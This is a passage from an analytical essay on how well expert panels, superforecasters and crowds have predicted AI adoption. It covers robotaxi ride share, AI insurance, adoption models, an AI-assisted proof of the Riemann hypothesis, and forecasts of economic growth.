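Some insurers are moving to exclude AI risks from existing types of cover, while others insure those risks separately. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI products since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays when AI performs worse than expected.

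When an insurer excludes a risk, the firm knows it will bear any loss itself. When a scan is misread, the doctor's malpractice policy usually matters more than general liability cover, so the standard exclusions may affect a hospital's booking chatbot more than its diagnostic software. Forecasters can't yet estimate the effect on adoption because there is no public data on how many firms accept exclusions or buy the new policies.

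### Two models of adoption

Two theoretical models from 2026 cover what might happen after regulators clear a product. In Ercole's model, a doctor can reject an AI tool, use it only for personal convenience, or reorganise work around it. His example is software that writes up consultations. A doctor who uses it only for convenience saves some typing, but the clinic can see more patients only if enough doctors change their appointments and the booking system and staff adapt.

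Partial use is stable because it benefits a doctor whatever colleagues do. Suppose it brings a doctor a benefit of 3 and a burden of 1, while full use brings a personal benefit of 2 and a burden of 5. Partial use then leaves the doctor 2 better off and full use 3 worse off, so full use is the better choice only if the doctor's share of the clinic's wider gain exceeds 5. If that gain is 20 and each doctor receives 20% of it, the share is 4 and no doctor has a reason to switch to full use. At 40%, the share is 8, and universal full use becomes stable as well. But the gain appears only when enough doctors take part, so a clinic that starts with partial use can stay there indefinitely, even though a survey would record 100% adoption.

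Ercole did not calibrate the model to data, and it has no term for approval, payment or liability. Some of its conclusions follow from its assumptions. For example, failed attempts can make later ones easier in the model because its equations lower the cost of reorganising whenever participation is high and never raise it. The model implies that tools for a single task should spread readily. FFR-CT is close to such a tool, yet most hospitals with the necessary scan did not bill for it in the first five years of Medicare payment. Use of FFR-CT has grown rapidly, however, so the prediction could still turn out right.

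*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* tests whether insurance would raise AI adoption by simulating 300 firms in 11 industries, including health care, over 300 days. A small language model makes each firm's decisions. Adoption ended at 84% with insurance available and 75% without it, but the gap averaged about 29 percentage points over the run, so in the simulation insurance mostly made firms adopt sooner.

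Part of this result comes from the simulation's rules, which lower the score a firm needs to adopt when insurance exists. Without insurance, the rules also make each firm count only 80% of its neighbours' adoption as evidence that AI works. Using fixed rules instead of a language model to make firms' decisions mattered almost as much as insurance did. It lowered final adoption in the insured market by about 8.5 points, to 76%.

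The simulation also leaves out problems that make real insurance difficult. In it, insured firms don't become careless, risky firms are no keener than others to buy cover, and insurers pay valid claims at once. No fault in a widely used AI model hits many firms together, although a hospital insurer would have good reason to fear this if most of its customers bought the same software. The main comparison rests on three pairs of runs, in which the final gap ranged from 6 to 13 points. Forecasters can't use either model to estimate how many real hospitals would buy AI if insurance or shared gains became available.

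## What expert panels predict, and how their forecasts compare so far

When no calibrated model exists, researchers can ask well-informed people for numerical forecasts and score them later. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has done this since June 2025 with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel's 339 experts are AI scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). FRI also asks the same questions of members of the public and about 60 superforecasters, who were among the most accurate entrants in earlier forecasting tournaments.

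### Doubling or tripling

FRI asked panelists what share of US ride-hailing trips self-driving cars would provide in 2027 and 2030, and gave them a baseline of 0.27% for late 2024. The question counts cars that reach Level 4 on the scale set by SAE, an engineering body. These cars need no human intervention while driving themselves, but may do so only in certain places or conditions.

The table compares the median forecasts with those of one superforecaster, Dan Mayland, who is also a co-author of the LEAP paper.

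| Forecaster | 2027 | 2030 | Yearly growth to 2027 | Yearly growth, 2027 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.3% | 20% | ×3.0 | ×1.4 |
| Public | 5% | 12% | ×2.6 | ×1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2% | 8% | ×1.9 | ×1.6 |
| Mayland | 2.2% | 17.3% | ×2.0 | ×2.0 |

Mayland's figures match yearly doubling from a starting share of 0.27%, which gives 2.2% after three years and 17.3% after six. The experts' figure for 2027 is 27 times the starting share, so the share would have to triple every year for three years to reach it.

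Growth then drops to 40% a year in the experts' forecasts. A logistic curve through the starting share and their two medians levels off at about 21%, which would mean robotaxis' share had almost finished growing by 2030. Few of the experts can have meant that. More likely, many chose a number for each date without checking the growth between the dates.

Some experts probably gave high figures for 2027 because of Tesla. One panelist extrapolated the growth of Waymo's fleet to get 1.4% of rides at the end of 2027, then raised the forecast because Tesla might deploy five times as many cars. If Tesla's share of rides were also five times Waymo's, the two companies together would provide 8.4%, slightly more than the experts' median.

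In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Reynolds asked Mayland how he reached his numbers. Mayland looked at how other technologies had spread and judged that robotaxis were near the start of the steep part of an S-curve. He then took a growth rate of yearly doubling from Waymo's figures and a Goldman Sachs analysis. He thought his 2027 forecast was lower than the experts' because he gave more weight to regulation and physical barriers, such as the need to expand city by city.

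But Mayland did not include any of these barriers as a variable or predict how they would change, so his forecast is a trend extrapolation. He used complements only as a reason not to forecast higher numbers. If his numbers prove accurate, their accuracy should be attributed to the trend.

He came closest to modelling a complement when he considered an accident followed by a regulatory backlash. A single year without growth would cut his 2030 figure from 17.3% to 8.6%, close to the superforecasters' median. If each of the six years carried the same independent risk of such a pause, a risk above about 11% a year would make at least one pause more likely than not and lower the median forecast to 8.6%. A forecaster using regulation to predict the share would therefore need to estimate that risk, and a fairly small change in it could halve the forecast.

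### The share in late 2026

FRI did not ask about 2026, but steady growth towards the 2027 figures would put the share at the end of 2026 at about 1.1% using Mayland's figure and 2.4% using the experts'. FRI estimated that Americans took 13.6 million ride-hailing trips a day in 2024, or about 95 million a week. The next table compares several estimates of Waymo's weekly rides in November 2026 with a market of that size and with one 20% larger.

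| Waymo's weekly rides | Share if the market has not grown | Share if it has grown by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000, the company's minimum | 0.53% | 0.44% |
| 650,000, a likelier figure | 0.68% | 0.57% |
| 900,000, probably a miscalculation | 0.95% | 0.79% |

All of these are below both paths. Assuming 650,000 rides and an unchanged market, Mayland's path is too high by a factor of about 1.6 and the experts' path by a factor of about 3.6. Waymo's target of a million rides a week by the end of 2026 would have put it almost exactly on Mayland's path.

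Other operators make little difference here. Zoox is small, and Tesla's supervised rides should not count as Level 4. Tesla acknowledged in a February filing with California's regulator that its service still depended on human drivers in the cars (DSHR's Blog, 2026). To close the gap between Waymo's likely figure and Mayland's path, Tesla would need about 3,000 driverless cars, each as busy as Waymo's.

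Part of Mayland's error came from a starting figure that was too high. FRI labelled it as the share for late 2024 but calculated it from the 250,000 weekly rides that Waymo reported in April 2025. In late October 2024, Waymo was providing about 150,000 rides a week, or 0.16% of the market. From then until November 2026, when weekly rides reached 650,000, they almost exactly doubled each year on average, so Mayland was about right on the average growth rate.

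The panel's forecast for generative AI at work is also hard to interpret because its starting figure was later revised. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030. FRI had told panelists that the share was 2% in November 2024, but a later version of the underlying study put it between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The forecast is nine times the original figure but about four times the revised midpoint. Panelists who reasoned from growth rates might have given a very different forecast if they had seen the revised figure.

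Robotaxi growth has slowed since April 2025 to roughly 83% a year, again assuming 650,000 rides. If that rate continued and the market stayed the same size, the share would be about 1.3% at the end of 2027 and 8% at the end of 2030. So the superforecasters' median for 2030 looks like the best of the four so far, but uncertainty about Waymo's current rides alone makes any share from about 4.5% to 11% consistent with recent growth.

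The experts' forecast for 2027 is much harder to defend. Even if Waymo reached its planned 20,000 cars by the end of that year, at 18 trips per car per day they would provide about 2.6% of rides. Reaching 7.3% would take about 55,000 cars. The experts allowed for a wide range of outcomes, but the median expert gave only a 25% chance that the share would be below 2.3%.

FRI's wording could lower the final figure further. The question covers trips in 2027, and FRI will use data up to 1 January 2028. If FRI counts the whole year, the early months will pull the share down. When rides double steadily during a year, the average for the year is about 72% of the rate at the end.

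### What forecasting crowds expected

Good Judgment Open, a site where anyone can enter forecasts, has already resolved several questions about robotaxis:

- Good Judgment Open's *In how many US metropolitan areas will Tesla operate a commercial ride-hailing service* (2025) concerned the end of 2025. The correct answer was two or three, to which the crowd gave 57%. It gave 24% to one area and 11% to four or more. Cars with safety drivers counted.
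- In *In how many countries, excluding China, will Baidu's Apollo Go operate* (2025), only paid rides without a backup driver counted. The crowd gave 74% to zero countries at the end of 2025, which was correct.
- For *In how many US metropolitan areas will Waymo One* (2025), the crowd gave 83% to the correct answer for the end of 2025, six or seven.
- *Before 1 January 2022, will a commercial, open to the public, ride-hailing* (2020) concerned a Chinese service with neither backup drivers nor remote operators. The crowd was certain by the close that none would start in time, and none did.

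These results look better than they are because the site reports the crowd's forecast from when the question closed, when forecasters could look up how many cities Waymo served. The 57% for Tesla is low for a fact that was nearly public, perhaps because some of the 32 forecasters had stopped updating their forecasts or were unsure how the site would count Tesla's service areas.

Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde (2018), in *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge*, report forecasts from an earlier tournament on whether Waymo would open a driverless service to the public before July 2018. The crowd's probability fell from about 75% to 15%, as most forecasters cited uncertainty, legal liability and consumers' mistrust. The organisers then resolved the question as yes in March 2018.

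The crowd's low forecast was wrong by the organisers' definition, which counted Waymo's programme for selected early riders and allowed an employee in the car as long as nobody sat in the driver's seat. By the stricter definition used for the robotaxi rollout, the service opened in October 2020, and the forecast was right. The forecasters' worry about complements was still a doubtful reason for it, since software probably held Waymo back in Phoenix.

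The same crowd also forecast regulation directly. In July 2017 it gave about a 70% chance that the US president would not sign a law that year exempting more self-driving cars from federal safety standards. Forecasters thought Congress was too busy, and their prediction was correct. But it is fairly easy to predict that a legislature won't act within five months, and doing so doesn't show that a crowd could predict the year in which it will.

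The crowd seems to have underestimated how quickly Waymo would enter new cities. In Good Judgment Open's companion question for the end of 2027, forecasters gave 42% to 13 metropolitan areas or fewer and only 2% to 23 or more. Waymo was already in 15 cities by October 2026 and had listed 15 more. (Cities and metropolitan areas don't match exactly.)

This also weakens Mayland's argument about expanding city by city. Waymo served four metropolitan areas in May 2025, so its number of cities nearly quadrupled while its rides grew about 2.6 times. If permission to enter cities had been the main limit on national growth, rides should have kept up better with the number of cities, even allowing for some lag because new cities start with few cars.

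### A task with few complements

AI does not need depots or insurers to prove theorems. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In August and September 2025, FRI asked its panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the remaining six. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a median expert forecast of 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters also gave about 20% for 2030.

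On 20 November 2026, about 14 months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that the company's AI, Claude, helped find it. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Checking a proof is a complement too, but it took little time here, because the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day, as they describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

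Even so, FRI may not be able to resolve its question for years. The question's terms require a credible report from the Clay Institute that a solution was found by AI, or by people who testify that AI helped them substantially. A majority of five specialists must also agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. The question resolves to no if the institute reports nothing by the deadline.

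The institute awards a prize only when a solution has been out in a qualifying publication for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it. If a journal published the proof in mid-2027, the earliest award would be in mid-2029. The one previous award came more than seven years after publication, and a similar delay would push this one well past 2030. But FRI refers to a report from the institute rather than a prize, so an earlier public statement might be enough.

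This makes the panel's score depend on the institute's decision as well as on the mathematics. FRI uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.64 if the institute recognises the proof by the end of 2030 and 0.04 if it doesn't. The waiting period delays recognition, but a forecaster who had read the rules could allow for it. Mayland did, giving 2% for 2027 and 40% for 2030.

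Mayland gave the higher figure mainly because Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said that his company might be about a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Press reports suggested that this was a problem about fluid flow. A different company solved a different problem, so Mayland's forecast was closer than the panel's partly by luck. One event also isn't enough to show that the experts, who gave it a 20% chance, were badly calibrated.

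The panel was also cautious about another measure of capability. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists forecast the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The best model managed 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, the research organisation METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

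Experts therefore seem to have underestimated how quickly AI capabilities would improve and overestimated how quickly robotaxis would be deployed. As Mayland suspected, people who predict the number of driverless cars from progress in AI could easily make the second mistake. But these are only three forecasts, and the robotaxi error does not clearly come from ignoring complements such as regulation and infrastructure. Panelists who counted on Tesla have so far been wrong about its cars driving without human supervision, which is largely a question of capability.

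### Disagreement about what capable AI would do

Karger and colleagues designed their survey to separate these two kinds of disagreement. They questioned economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Respondents forecast the US economy as they actually expected it to develop, and then again under each of three scenarios for AI capability in 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
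- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

An ability counts in these scenarios only if AI can perform it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that regulation, social norms and the difficulty of integration could still delay its use. The scenarios therefore describe capability in nearly the sense used here, and respondents had to judge the other conditions for adoption themselves.

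Economists on average gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress. Yet the median forecast in every group was for GDP growth of 2.5% a year, compared with the 2.0% that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect over the medium term. Under the rapid scenario, economists forecast 3.5%, which is far closer to Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation than to their fast one. Economists' forecasts also varied much more under the rapid scenario than when they considered all possibilities.

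Karger and colleagues then found that most of the variation in long-run forecasts came from different beliefs about the effects of a scenario, rather than about which scenario would happen.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose two economists expect growth of 3.5% under rapid progress and 2.3% otherwise, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 50%. Their overall forecasts are 2.4% and 2.9%. Now suppose both give rapid progress a 30% chance and still expect 2.3% growth without it, but one expects it to bring growth of 2.5% and the other 8%. Their overall forecasts are 2.4% and 4.0%, about three times as far apart as in the first case, although they agree about capability.

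Cunningham (2025) argues, by contrast, that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast its capabilities will improve. The survey is good evidence against this, but not conclusive, because the scenarios fix capability only in 2030, while the long-run forecasts extend to 2050. Two economists who accept the rapid scenario may still disagree about what AI will be able to do in 2045, and the calculation would count that as a disagreement about effects. Some respondents may also have found the rapid scenario so implausible that they imagined a weaker one.

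The result also doesn't show how much of the disagreement concerns complements. Respondents explained their modest growth forecasts by citing slow adoption, infrastructure and policy, but also an ageing population and historical growth rates. An economist who accepts the weak-link models could expect every firm to use AI heavily and still forecast slow growth.

FRI separately asked its panelists to predict what share of them would say in 2030 that regulation, cost, unreliability or difficult integration had significantly slowed adoption. Their answers will show which obstacles experts blame, but not how many AI-driven rides or AI-assisted work hours each obstacle prevented. A more useful survey would ask for the robotaxi share in 2030 under two assumptions, one in which every state allows driverless service by 2028 and one in which no further state does. The difference would show how much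 each panelist thinks state permission affects that share, and FRI could later score the forecast for whichever assumption came closer to what happened.
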